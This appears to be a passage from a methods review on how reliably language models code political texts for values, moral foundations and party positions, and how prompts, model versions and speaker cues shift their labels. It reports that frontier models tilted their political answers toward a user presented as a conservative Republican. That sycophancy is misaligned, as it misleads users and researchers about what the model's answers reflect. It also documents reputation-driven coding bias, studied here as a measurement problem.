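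The closest evidence for Schwartz's values comes from other kinds of text. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to find values and GPT-4.1 to judge whether the text encouraged or discouraged acting on them. On 240 examples, the models agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62, which, like alpha, adjusts for chance. Two people reached 0.75 when deciding which values were present. The models did fairly well, but news and manifestos may be harder, and 240 examples are too few to say much about rare values.

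### Moral foundations

*Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) tested somewhat newer models on moral foundations theory, which has far fewer categories. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick coded more than 100,000 texts from social networks, news and discussion forums. The models generally ranked among the top quarter of human coders and overlooked far fewer moral appeals than people did.

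This looks much better than the results on Schwartz's values, but Skorski and Landowska used a different measure, balanced accuracy. It averages the share of texts with a label that the coder marks and the share of texts without it that the coder leaves unmarked. When a label is rare, a coder can mark it far too often and still score well.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 sentences appeal to loyalty. A model finds 18 of them but also marks 98 of the other 980, so it classifies 90% of each group correctly and its balanced accuracy is 0.90. A person finds only 12 but wrongly marks just 20 others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.79. The model scores higher on this measure, but its F1 is 0.26 and the person's is 0.46, because most of the sentences the model marked don't appeal to loyalty. The moral foundations in Skorski and Landowska's texts may well be more common than this, but their result is still compatible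 with a model that marks them too readily.

Older tools for finding moral foundations are a poor alternative. Many count words from a list, such as "harm" or "justice". Rehbein and colleagues had trained coders label moral language in German manifestos on migration, culture and the media, and applied several word-based measures to the same texts. None of the measures reproduced the trends the coders found.

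The tools also disagree with one another. Stecker and Hopp (2025), in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, applied a range of ready-made tools to 810 manifestos from 29 countries. When they repeated an earlier study of how parties' ideology relates to the moral foundations they invoke, changing the tool could reverse the direction of the result. Two tools can both produce a score labelled "loyalty" without measuring the same thing. Before using a prompted model, researchers should check its labels against human coding of the same kind of text.

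### Weak models or unsettled labels?

The experts who coded ValuesML reached an alpha of only 0.486. This figure can't be compared directly with the best system's macro-F1 of 0.39, so the two scores don't show that the system is close to human performance.

Unlike F1, alpha is adjusted for chance agreement. If two coders each mark 50 of 100 sentences at random, their choices will overlap on about 25, so their F1 will be about 0.5 and their alpha about zero. If each marks only 2 sentences at random, their F1 will be about 0.02 and their alpha will still be about zero. An F1 of 0.4 could therefore be worse than guessing for a common value but fairly good for a rare one.

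The two figures also cover different decisions, because the experts' alpha excludes cases where only one coder saw a value, whereas missed and false labels both lower a system's F1. Macro-F1 also gives rare values more weight than alpha does, and it is calculated against the final curated labels, not individual coders' labels. A fair comparison would calculate macro-F1 for individual experts using the same sentences and reference labels.

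Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, did something similar with three other English collections. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on the label that most coders had chosen for each text. They then measured how well the classifier's labels, and the majority labels themselves, matched those of each individual coder. The scores below are average F1.

| Texts | Labels | Majority vote | Classifier |
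|---|---|---|---|
| Short arguments | Schwartz's values | 0.795 | 0.619 |
| Reddit posts | Moral foundations | 0.745 | 0.727 |
| Tweets | Moral foundations | 0.650 | 0.733 |

On the moral foundations, the classifier matched individual coders about as well as the majority vote did, or better. The main limit on agreement therefore seems to be disagreement between coders rather than a weak model. For example, two coders labelled a tweet calling for humility and compassion in a leader "care" and a third labelled it "fairness", so no single label could have matched all three.

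On Schwartz's values, the classifier did much worse than the majority vote. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifier, because each coder's own label helps decide the majority. But the same advantage exists in the other two collections, where the classifier still did well. Models therefore probably had room to improve at recognising values, at least for short arguments and this older kind of classifier.

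Falk and Lapesa also tested whether models were least certain about the texts that coders disagreed on, by comparing the spread of a model's predictions with the spread of the coders' labels. For values, the best correlation was only 0.25, compared with 0.41 for Reddit posts and 0.54 for tweets. Researchers therefore can't rely on a model's confidence to find the arguments that people would label differently. The best results came from a classifier trained on how many coders had chosen each label. Models trained only on the majority label tended to be more certain about longer arguments, although coders disagreed more about those.

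Milkova and Rudnev (2026) provide similar evidence for a prompted model in *Detecting Basic Values in A Noisy Russian Social Media Text Data*. They had GPT-4 and three experts label 1,000 posts from the Russian network VKontakte with Schwartz's original ten values. GPT-4 did best on benevolence (F1 of 0.75), where the experts also agreed most, and did poorly on conformity, where they agreed least.

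Hedonism is an important exception to this pattern. The experts agreed about it more than about most values, yet GPT-4 scored only 0.34 on it, so disagreement over the labels can't be the main reason for the low score.

When the researchers merged the ten values into four broad groups, GPT-4's overall F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.64. GPT-4 had evidently confused some related values with each other, a kind of mistake that matters less for many research questions. But part of the increase would have happened anyway, because broad groups are more common than single values and a coder is more likely to match them by chance.

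GPT-4's errors also leaned towards openness to change. It placed about 10% of the posts that experts had labelled as conservation in the openness-to-change group, but only 2% of posts went the other way. A typical example is "I follow a healthy lifestyle". The experts connected such posts with security, apparently because people fear illness, while Milkova and Rudnev suspect that GPT-4 took them to be about self-improvement. Either reading is reasonable for a single post, but a model that consistently chooses self-improvement across a million posts will make Russian social media look more open to change than the experts would.

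## How much do results depend on the prompt and the model?

GPT-4 leaned towards openness to change when labelling the Russian posts, but that result comes from one model and one prompt. Labels can change if a researcher rewords the prompt, uses another model, or repeats the work after the provider has altered the model. Even an exact repeat can change some labels. Some of these differences matter more than others, and their effect also depends on whether a study uses single labels or averages.

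### Running the same prompt again

A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a program then picks a word. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 1, it answers "yes" in about 60% of runs. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At 0.5, the share of "yes" answers is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. At zero, the program always picks the more likely answer.

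Researchers often set the temperature to zero to make their results repeatable. Benoit and colleagues did this when they placed parties on issues, and where possible they also fixed the seed, the number that starts the random choices. Some models' answers still varied slightly between runs. The researchers suspect random steps or undocumented features in the way providers run the models. When two answers are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model gives.

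Setting the temperature to zero also hides uncertainty, because a sentence with a 51% probability of "yes" gets the same label as one with 99%. Even if the setting makes labels consistent, they can still be wrong.

Researchers can measure this kind of variation by coding the same texts several times and calculating alpha between the runs, as if each run were a separate coder. Nakamura and colleagues found that differences between runs of one model can help identify ambiguous texts, though not always equally well. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of that signal.

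### Changing the wording

Benoit and colleagues tested nine wordings of their scoring prompt, combining three descriptions of the model (as a social scientist with a PhD, as "highly intelligent", or as a professor of economics) with three encouragements ("This will be fun!", "Think carefully about your answer" and "I really need your help"). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro used each wording to score 16 manifestos on six issues, which produced 2,592 scores.

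Only 157 scores (6%) differed from the score that most of the nine wordings gave, nearly always by a single point on the seven-point scale. In almost half of these cases, the wordings had split 6–3 or 5–4, as expected for a party that falls between two points. No phrase had a consistent effect. For example, "This will be fun!" produced 14 outlying scores when it followed "highly intelligent" but only 4 when it followed the mention of an economics professor.

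Changing the task had larger effects than these changes in wording. In an early version, each model wrote one summary covering all six issues, and the results depended somewhat on the order of the issues. Decentralisation came last, and its summary was sometimes cut off. Longer instructions for the summaries tended to lower the correlation with experts, perhaps because the models ignored relevant passages that the instructions didn't mention. An 11-point scale with descriptions only at its two ends also did worse than the seven-point scale with a description for every point.

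Nakamura and colleagues similarly found that, once a codebook is clear, assigning the model a role matters much less than stating explicit classification rules.

### Does the standard prompting advice work?

Prompting guides often recommend giving the model an expert role, adding examples and asking it to reason step by step. *Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tested this advice on six open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models came out between July 2024 and August 2025 and have 20 to 72 billion parameters.

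The models coded four kinds of political text:

- speeches at meetings of EU finance ministers, for how far the speaker approved of a proposal
- sentences from the European Parliament, for whether they made the effects of climate change seem near or distant
- American news articles, for whether they described the economy positively
- speeches in New Zealand's parliament, for which of eight broad categories based on the Manifesto Project's scheme they belonged to

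The researchers fixed the definitions and examples in advance, then varied the model, its size, the use of examples and the style of the prompt. The table shows how each piece of advice affected macro-F1, averaged over the four tasks.

| Advice | Result |
|---|---|
| Add coded examples | DeepSeek R1 gained about 0.05, but GPT OSS lost about 0.04 and Qwen 3 about 0.03 |
| Give the model an expert role | Llama 3.1 fell from about 0.40 to below 0.30, while GPT OSS and DeepSeek R1 improved |
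| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | Llama 3.1 and GPT OSS improved, but DeepSeek R1 got worse |
| Use a larger model | Gemma 3 improved up to a point, Qwen 3 rose and fell with size, and DeepSeek R1 did best at 8 billion parameters |

GPT OSS and Qwen 3 scored best without examples, so following the usual advice to add them would have made their results worse. The expert role and step-by-step reasoning had almost no effect on average, because gains for some models cancelled losses for others.

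The effects on individual tasks were sometimes much larger. On the climate task, the expert role cut Llama 3.1's score from 0.57 to 0.23, while step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.64. On the economic news, step-by-step reasoning cut DeepSeek R1's score from 0.71 to 0.47. McLaren and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning may have led the model to abandon correct first judgements.

Some of the variation is probably due to chance, because the models ran at temperatures between 0.6 and 1 and part of the climate score is based on only about 45 sentences. But a fall from 0.57 to 0.23 is hard to explain by chance alone.

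The large effect of adding a role here is compatible with Benoit and colleagues' finding that roles hardly mattered. Benoit and colleagues compared roles only with one another, whereas McLaren and colleagues compared prompts with and without a role. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

The evidence supports testing each set-up on human-coded texts from the task at hand. McLaren and colleagues recommend comparing models first, because the choice of model made the most difference, then trying examples in the prompt, and changing the prompt style only if the results are still poor.

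Researchers must also choose whether to show the model its earlier classifications. Kravets-Meinke and colleagues advise keeping texts separate, but *Memory Is All You Need* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 did 5 to 25% better on two political science data sets when shown their previous classifications. With this method, a label may depend on which texts came before it, so researchers who use it should also try a different order.

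### Changing the model

McLaren and colleagues tested models on four tasks, and a different model did best on each: Llama 3.1 on the ministers' speeches, Qwen 3 on climate, DeepSeek R1 on economic news and GPT OSS on the New Zealand speeches. The best and worst models' average macro-F1 scores differed by more than 0.15. A model's success on one political task is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

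Model names can also mislead. DeepSeek R1's strange peak at 8 billion parameters is probably due to the 8-billion version being built from a Llama model, while the versions closest to it in size were built from Qwen models. The model names in the researchers' software didn't show this difference, and the researchers discovered it only when they investigated the peak.

The choice of model also matters more or less depending on the difficulty of the task. *Gaging LLMs' strengths and weaknesses in political content analysis* (Puschmann and Meyer, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B with two simpler types of classifier on German news. The simpler classifiers did well at deciding whether an article was political or covered a given issue. The large models did better at judging an article's stance on climate policy, provided they had suitable instructions.

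Party positions depended much less on the choice of model. Benoit and colleagues repeated their whole analysis with three open-weight models: DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. The table shows how closely the average scores from these models matched those from the three commercial models, and how closely two runs of the commercial models, three months apart, matched each other.

| Issue | Commercial and open-weight models | Commercial models, first and second runs |
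|---|---|---|
| Taxes and spending | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Social questions | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Immigration | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| European integration | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Environment | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Decentralisation | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Switching to other models changed the results on decentralisation less than rerunning the commercial models did. The low figures are therefore probably due more to the narrow range of positions in the manifestos than to the choice of models.

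The averages hide some differences between models. On the environment, Gemma's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.86, DeepSeek's at 0.79 and Llama's at 0.68. A researcher who used only Llama would have had a much worse measure than one who used only Gemma, the smallest of the three, so averaging scores from several models protects against choosing a poor one.

Benoit and colleagues also measured how well individual models agreed with their own earlier scores and with one another. Alpha was 0.93 within models and 0.92 between them on immigration, but only 0.62 and 0.57 on decentralisation. The researchers call these figures high by human standards, but the manifesto coders they use for comparison had the harder task of labelling single statements.

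### When the provider changes the model

Commercial models change over time, and providers can alter or withdraw them without notice. Several researchers, including Barrie, Palmer and Spirling in *Replication for Language Models* (2024), have raised concerns about whether others can repeat work that relies on language models. Benoit and colleagues responded by rerunning their analysis.

They first ran it in August and September 2024, and again in December. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had released new versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the version of Gemini stayed the same. Differences between the two rounds therefore combine the effect of new versions with ordinary variation between runs. Both Claude versions were called "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", so anyone repeating the work needs the full version name, which includes a release date.

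The correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 on five issues show that the parties' relative positions barely changed. But the correlation with experts rose from 0.76 in the first run to 0.82 in the second on the environment, and from 0.40 to 0.49 on decentralisation. If the main results had come from the first run, the models would have fallen clearly short of the experts' own 0.84 on the environment.

This test doesn't measure silent updates, where a provider changes the model but keeps the version name. To detect one, a researcher could recode a fixed set of texts every few weeks and check whether the labels change more than they do between two runs on the same day. An open-weight model avoids the problem, because researchers can save its files, as Benoit and colleagues did, and keep using the same version.

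### Why averages can be stable when labels are not

Nakamura and colleagues found that, for most models, small changes to the prompt altered labels much more often on texts that people also disagreed about. This helps explain why studies disagree about how sensitive models are to the prompt. Every reasonable wording leads to the same label when a text is clear, but a small change can change the label when it is borderline.

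These changes can cancel out in a party's overall position, and Benoit and colleagues removed more of the variation by averaging scores across combinations of models. On the environment, in the first run without examples, scores from a single combination of a summarising model and a scoring model correlated with the experts' scores at 0.67 on average. Averaging the scores from all nine combinations raised the correlation to 0.76.

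Even a high correlation leaves room for changes that matter. If two runs have the same average and spread, the standard deviation of the change in a party's score is

s × √(2 × (1 − r))

where s is the standard deviation of the parties' positions and r is the correlation between the runs. If s is 1.5 points on the seven-point scale, a correlation of 0.97 means that scores typically change by about 0.4 points, and a correlation of 0.92 means about 0.6. This hardly matters when comparing a green party with a radical-right party, but it could reverse the order of two similar parties.

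Changes in labels don't always cancel out, either. Suppose two manifestos have 500 sentences each, and each contains 50 clear appeals to security. The first also has 30 borderline appeals and the second has 5. With one prompt, a model marks only the clear appeals, which make up 10% of each manifesto. With another prompt, it also marks the borderline ones, and the shares become 16% and 11%. This difference would be significant in a standard statistical test (p ≈ 0.02), even though the model gave 96.5% of the sentences the same label with both prompts.

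Puschmann and Meyer, citing work by Farjam and colleagues, argue that unstable labels may be a sign of a vague category rather than a weak model. In this example, researchers should state in the codebook whether borderline appeals count. Until they do, neither prompt is wrong, and the research question has no single answer.

### Can the choice of prompt or model change a conclusion?

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often choices like these lead to false conclusions. The "hacking" in the title refers to p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

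The researchers collected 37 coding tasks from 21 published data sets, including several that used manifestos. They had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and again with each set of model labels, and treated the human result as correct.

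The table gives the error rates for some of the models. A "false difference" means that only the model's labels showed a significant difference, and a "missed difference" means that only the human labels did. In a "reversed difference", both showed significant differences, but in opposite directions.

| Labels from | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
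| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 27% | 32% | 4% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The first column covers hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, and the next two cover those where they did. The overall error gives both groups equal weight, so it is half the sum of the three rates. Larger models made fewer errors, but the gains shrank as size increased. Going from 1 to 8 billion parameters cut Llama's overall error by about 14 percentage points, and going from 8 to 70 billion cut it by only 5 more. The study didn't include any models from 2026, which may do better.

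All these errors occurred at temperature zero. Their rate ranged from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on the hardest tasks, which included sorting manifesto statements into detailed issue categories. Accurate labels could still lead to a wrong conclusion. On one task, some labels with a weighted F1 of 0.93 did so half the time.

The study counts a p-value of 0.04 from human labels and 0.06 from a model's labels as opposite conclusions, although the results are almost the same. Errors were most common near this significance threshold, but they remained substantial even for clear results. The study also didn't measure how often a second team of human coders would have reversed the first team's conclusions, so it doesn't show how much of the risk is specific to models. On the other hand, the researchers removed texts on which human coders disagreed, so coding a full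 set of texts may be harder than these tests suggest.

Baumann and colleagues also asked how easily someone could get a result they wanted by choosing the model and prompt. When the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one for 94% of the hypotheses. When there was a difference, some combination hid it in 98% of cases and reversed it in 68%. With only the seven best models, a researcher could still create a false difference for about 70% of the hypotheses and hide a real one for about 68%. A reader who saw only the chosen combination could not tell that others gave different results.

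In a statistical model of what predicts false conclusions, the type of prompt and its level of detail accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation. This analysis tested whether some kinds of prompt are safer in general, after taking accuracy into account. It doesn't rule out effects on individual conclusions, because a change of wording can improve one conclusion and worsen another. Prompt wording can therefore have little effect on average and still give a dishonest researcher many results to choose from.

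### Fixing the prompt in advance

Baumann and colleagues recommend preregistration, publicly recording the model, prompt and settings before seeing the results. This stops researchers from choosing a prompt because it supports their hypothesis, but it doesn't ensure that the prompt is good. With GPT-4o, a researcher who committed to a single prompt in advance would still have faced an error risk of about 31% on these tests. Preregistering several reasonable combinations of model, prompt and settings and reporting them all also shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice.

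Researchers need to refine a prompt before they settle on it, and choosing the version that scores best on a sample can make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose ten prompts are each correct on 80% of all texts, and a researcher tests them on a sample of 100. Chance typically moves each score by about four percentage points, so if the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 86%. In practice the prompts will share many errors, which makes the exaggeration smaller but doesn't remove it.

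McLaren and colleagues recommend dividing the human-coded texts into three parts. Researchers take examples for the prompt from one part, compare prompts and models on another, and use the last part only once, to test the final choice. They can avoid much of this tuning by giving the model the human coders' codebook unchanged, but they still need to compare its labels with human labels to find and correct errors.

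## Do models code differently depending on who is speaking?

Researchers who fix a prompt in advance must still decide how much to tell the model about a text's source. Some give the model the party's name along with the text, and in other studies the name appears in the passage itself. If the name changes the label, two parties that publish the same sentence will seem to hold different positions.

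### A model's opinions and its coding

Worries about this usually start from tests of the models' own opinions, in which models tend to answer political questions as people on the left do. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six frontier models and found the same lean. When the prompt presented the user as a conservative Republican, however, the models' answers to questions from the American Trends Panel, a Pew survey, moved 28 to 62 percentage points to the right, and all six models crossed the midpoint between the parties. Presenting the user as a progressive Democrat had a much smaller effect. The usual tests therefore measure both the models' lean and how they adapt to the person they appear to be talking to.

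A test of a model's political opinions can't show whether its coding is biased. A model whose answers favour more immigration can still recognise that "We will close the border" opposes it, just as a left-wing political scientist can. And even a model with perfectly balanced opinions could misread one party's statements more often than another's.

A model's coding is biased if its errors differ by party, ideology or source. Suppose two models each code 200 statements on immigration, 100 from a left-wing party and 100 from a right-wing one, and each model mislabels 20. The first makes ten errors on each party's statements, five too favourable to immigration and five too hostile. The second makes all 20 errors on the right-wing party's statements, coding neutral statements as hostile. Both models are 90% accurate, but only the second is biased, and it will make the right-wing party look more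 hostile to immigration than it is.

Errors can also be uneven because some texts are harder to classify. In *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025) tested seven models on classifying whether a statement supports or opposes a given target, using three data sets and four styles of prompt. Accuracy differed significantly between political tasks, mainly from one data set to another, and varied little between models or prompts. It also fell when the target was ambiguous. This suggests that the texts mattered more than the leanings of particular models. The errors can still do harm, since a party that expresses itself less clearly will get less accurate labels.

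### Ten people and 200 statements

Researchers can test whether a speaker's name affects coding by changing only the name and keeping the rest of the text the same. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, did this with ten human coders and 200 statements on immigration from Austrian manifestos. They removed the original party names, references to neighbouring sentences and gender-sensitive language. Then they added a party cue at random or left the statement without one. One coder might see "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", while another saw the same statement attributed to the Freedom Party.

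The four parties were the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats (SPÖ), the centre-right People's Party (ÖVP) and the radical-right Freedom Party (FPÖ). Coders labelled each statement as positive or negative about immigration and multiculturalism, or as neutral or unclear. They had examples of positive and negative statements.

The Greens' name made coders more likely to choose a favourable label, and the Freedom Party's name made them less likely to. In one analysis, the Greens' name multiplied the odds of a more favourable label by about 2.6, and the Freedom Party's name roughly halved them. The names of the two centrist parties had no detectable effect. However, the estimates are imprecise because there were only 2,000 labels, and the data are compatible with a centrist effect up to about 40% as large as the Greens'.

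Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer also suggest that coders rely on the party's name when a statement is ambiguous, as many of the statements are (for example, "Immigration will be clearly regulated"). But in their appendix analyses, they did not find that the names had a significantly stronger effect on ambiguous statements than on clear ones. The names could still change the labels of ambiguous statements more often, because an effect of the same size changes a borderline label more easily than a clear one.

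Van der Velden and colleagues also hid the party's name from some participants in their Dutch and American experiment. Hiding it made participants only about five percentage points less likely to read a position into a vague statement, so the name is not the main reason they do so.

### The same experiment with models

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the Austrian statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model coded all five versions of the 200 statements at temperature zero, with a new session each time. The researchers repeated this ten times and used each model's most frequent label.

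The table shows how adding a party's name to the statements changed their labels. The figures for models are averages across all four, in percentage points.

| Party name added | People | Models: "positive" labels | Models: "negative" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | More favourable | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | No clear effect | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | No clear effect | Slightly fewer | Slightly more |
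| Freedom Party (radical right) | Less favourable | −15.9 | +17.2 |

The effect of the People's Party's name was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for differences between the statements. The other three effects were significant either way.

These effects add up when a researcher compares parties. If the Greens and the Freedom Party had both published these 200 statements, the models would have labelled the Freedom Party's "negative" about 28 percentage points more often (17.2 + 10.9).

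Vallejo Vera and Driggers attribute the effect to what the models learned about the parties in training. A second experiment supports this explanation. It used 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive subjects where the parties have no well-known positions. Which party's name the researchers added made no consistent difference, but adding any name made GPT-3.5 choose "negative" more often and GPT-4o choose it less often.

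Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effects when Vallejo Vera and Driggers tried it with the immigration statements. Labels for statements with the Greens' or Social Democrats' names became more positive than under the original prompt. Asking the models to answer as an average or poorly informed citizen did not help either. This is a reason for caution about studies that rely on such an instruction, as Corti and Siraj's did. Deleting the name before coding is a better safeguard, though not a complete one.

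### Are models more biased than people?

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that models rely on party names more than people do, but some of their figures support this less clearly than they appear to. They used logistic regression, which expresses each effect as a coefficient. In analyses that account for differences between statements, the coefficient for the Greens' name is 0.96 for people and 2.37 for models, so the effect looks about two and a half times as large for models.

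But these coefficients aren't directly comparable, because they measure an effect relative to the variation that the analysis leaves unexplained. Ten people disagree for many reasons unrelated to parties. A model at temperature zero gives nearly the same answer every time, so the same influence from a party's name produces a larger coefficient. Without controls for the statements, which leaves more variation unexplained, the models' coefficient for the Greens' name is only 0.56, although the labels are exactly the same.

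Percentages of labels give a fairer comparison. When a statement carried the Freedom Party's name, GPT-3.5 was 27 percentage points more likely than people to call it negative, and GPT-4o was 25 points more likely. Part of this gap is not due to the name, because both models also chose "negative" more often than people did when no name was given.

Adding the Social Democrats' name to statements led GPT-4o to change 18% of its "neutral" labels to "positive" and none to "negative". People's labels changed in both directions about equally often. When a statement already seemed negative, adding the Freedom Party's name made the models label it negative almost every time, compared with 80% of the time for people. Each person saw only one version of a statement, so the human figures also include ordinary disagreement between coders. Even so, GPT-4o's changes all went in the direction of the party's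 reputation, which random disagreement would not produce.

GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders also depended on the party. Its alpha averaged 0.55 but ranged from 0.68 for statements with the Social Democrats' name to 0.37 for those with the Freedom Party's. Reporting only the average would hide that the labels were much less reliable for one party.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment covered one country and mainly one issue. No one appears to have published a repeat with models from 2026 or a version in which the coders had to identify values. The effect could well be larger for values, because the value a statement expresses often depends on the speaker's reasons. "We need a fair immigration policy" might suggest equality if the Greens say it and the protection of citizens' own interests if the Freedom Party does.

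### When should a coder know who is speaking?

It is sometimes reasonable to use the speaker's identity when coding a text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which could be a promise of help or a threat of deportation. Someone who knows the speaker's party can reasonably guess which is meant. The speaker's name is therefore relevant evidence in a study of how voters will understand a particular politician's words, but in a study of the position the text itself takes, the correct label is "unclear", whoever wrote it.

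Knowledge of a party's reputation is most harmful in studies of change. Suppose the Freedom Party replaces its demands for less immigration with vague promises of "an orderly system". A coder who interprets those promises using the party's past positions will keep recording the old position, and the researcher will conclude that nothing has changed. The labels would be wrong about what the manifesto says even if they matched what the party's leaders privately want.

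Some codebooks do require facts from outside the passage. The Manifesto Project's category for special foreign relationships applies to different countries depending on where the party is from. In the German speech that quoted the Greens' call for "fair digital markets", a coder has to know that the speaker was a Christian Democrat to avoid attributing the appeal to him. In both cases the coder uses identity to apply a rule, not to fill in missing content by assuming what such a party usually believes. A codebook should state which facts about the speaker coders may use and for what purpose, and people and models should receive the same facts.

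### Why names matter less in long texts

These results seem to conflict with the test by Benoit and colleagues, in which removing party names from GPT-4o's summaries barely changed its scores. The main difference is probably the amount of text. A single sentence about "modern" immigration policy leaves the reader to guess nearly everything about that policy, while a long summary describes what the party proposes.

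Suppose a coder gives a party's reputation as much weight as one informative sentence. Reputation then determines half of the score for a text with one such sentence, but only 1/21, or about 5%, for a text with 20.

The test could also have missed a small effect that pushed left-wing and right-wing parties further apart, because correlation doesn't change when all scores are stretched by the same factor. Researchers who repeat the test should also compare the distance between parties with and without names. A good result for summaries doesn't show that names are safe to include when a model codes one sentence at a time.

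### An author's nationality

Sources other than parties also affect models. *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) on 4,800 statements about 24 topics, including public health and international relations. Each model rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions. One condition gave no information about the author. In the others, the prompt attributed the statement to a person, to a person from France, China or the United States, or to a language model.

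When no source was named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of models. The same four models had written all the statements, so this result doesn't show that they would agree as closely about political writing by humans.

Germani and Spitale found that all four models agreed less with statements when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China" than when it gave no source. The drop was largest in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, at about 6 percentage points across all topics. On international politics, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek, 14 for Grok, 5 for Mistral and 3 for o3-mini, although Mistral's drop was not statistically significant. On the war in Gaza, however, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed about one point more with statements attributed to Chinese people than with unattributed ones.

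In one case, DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its written reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China, and so should not favour independence.

This differs from the party-cue effect, in which models coded vague Austrian statements in line with the party's reputation. Here the statement was clear, and the model rated it lower because it did not match what the model associated with the author.

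Rating how much one agrees with a statement is also a different task from coding it. A coder who only had to record whether the statement supports independence might have answered "yes" in both cases. The study is therefore a warning about questions that mix description with evaluation, such as how reasonable or extreme a speech is. A press release about the study from Informationsdienst Wissenschaft recommends submitting the same text with and without its source and comparing the answers. This takes little effort, and researchers can do it before they have any human labels.

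### Praise for a politician as a cue

Models can also rely too heavily on political signals within a text. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) examined 9,830 news articles that experts at AllSides, a company that rates media bias, had labelled left, centre or right. GPT-4o mini, a version of it fine-tuned for this task, and Llama 3.3 70B labelled the same articles. Chatterjee then estimated how much a favourable or unfavourable tone towards a topic influenced the experts' labels and those of each model.

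For clearly partisan topics, tone generally shifted people's and models' labels in the same direction. A favourable tone towards the Republican Party moved labels to the right, and one towards Barack Obama or healthcare moved them to the left. But the effects were about two to three times as large for the two models without further training as for the experts.

In coverage of Donald Trump, for example, a change from a fairly unfavourable tone to a fairly favourable one shifted the experts' labels by 0.14 on a scale where left is 0, centre is 1 and right is 2. The same change shifted GPT-4o mini's labels by 0.26 and Llama's by 0.32. After further training, GPT-4o mini's shift was 0.16, close to the experts'. A researcher who used labels from the models without further training to study how tone relates to ideology would find the correct direction but overestimate the strength of the relationship.

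The exact size of this exaggeration is uncertain. Llama also produced the tone scores, so any mistake that affected both its tone score and its ideology label would make the two seem more closely related. The experts may also have considered an outlet's reputation, which would make the article's tone matter less to them. The experts' shift on Trump is uncertain too, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.27, which includes GPT-4o mini's original result but not Llama's.

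The comparison still shows that a model can respond to politics in the same direction as people but too strongly. Party names had a similar effect in the Austrian experiment, and in both cases models coded politically opposed texts as further apart than people did.

### Checking the result with models of different leanings

Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out this kind of bias in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, a study of 408,464 American news programmes broadcast between 2013 and 2025. GPT-4o scored a sample of about 86,000 five-minute segments from 0 (strongly liberal) to 100 (strongly conservative). The researchers then trained a smaller neural network on these scores and used it to score the remaining 3.4 million.

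Dutta and colleagues found that more than 90% of Fox News programmes leaned conservative, while only about 55% of MSNBC's and 30% of CNN's leaned liberal. A coder with a liberal bias could produce this result even if the stations were equally partisan. The study counts scores below 40 as liberal and above 60 as conservative. If a typical MSNBC programme belonged at 35 and a typical Fox programme at 65, a coder that placed everything six points too far to the right would score them 41 and 71, so MSNBC would look neutral and Fox strongly conservative.

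Dutta and colleagues therefore repeated their main analyses on a random sample of the data with Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3.1. Earlier research had described Grok as conservative and Gemini as closer to neutral. The models differed in where they placed the segments and how widely they spread them, but the main findings held with all four. This is good evidence that the asymmetry isn't peculiar to GPT-4o.

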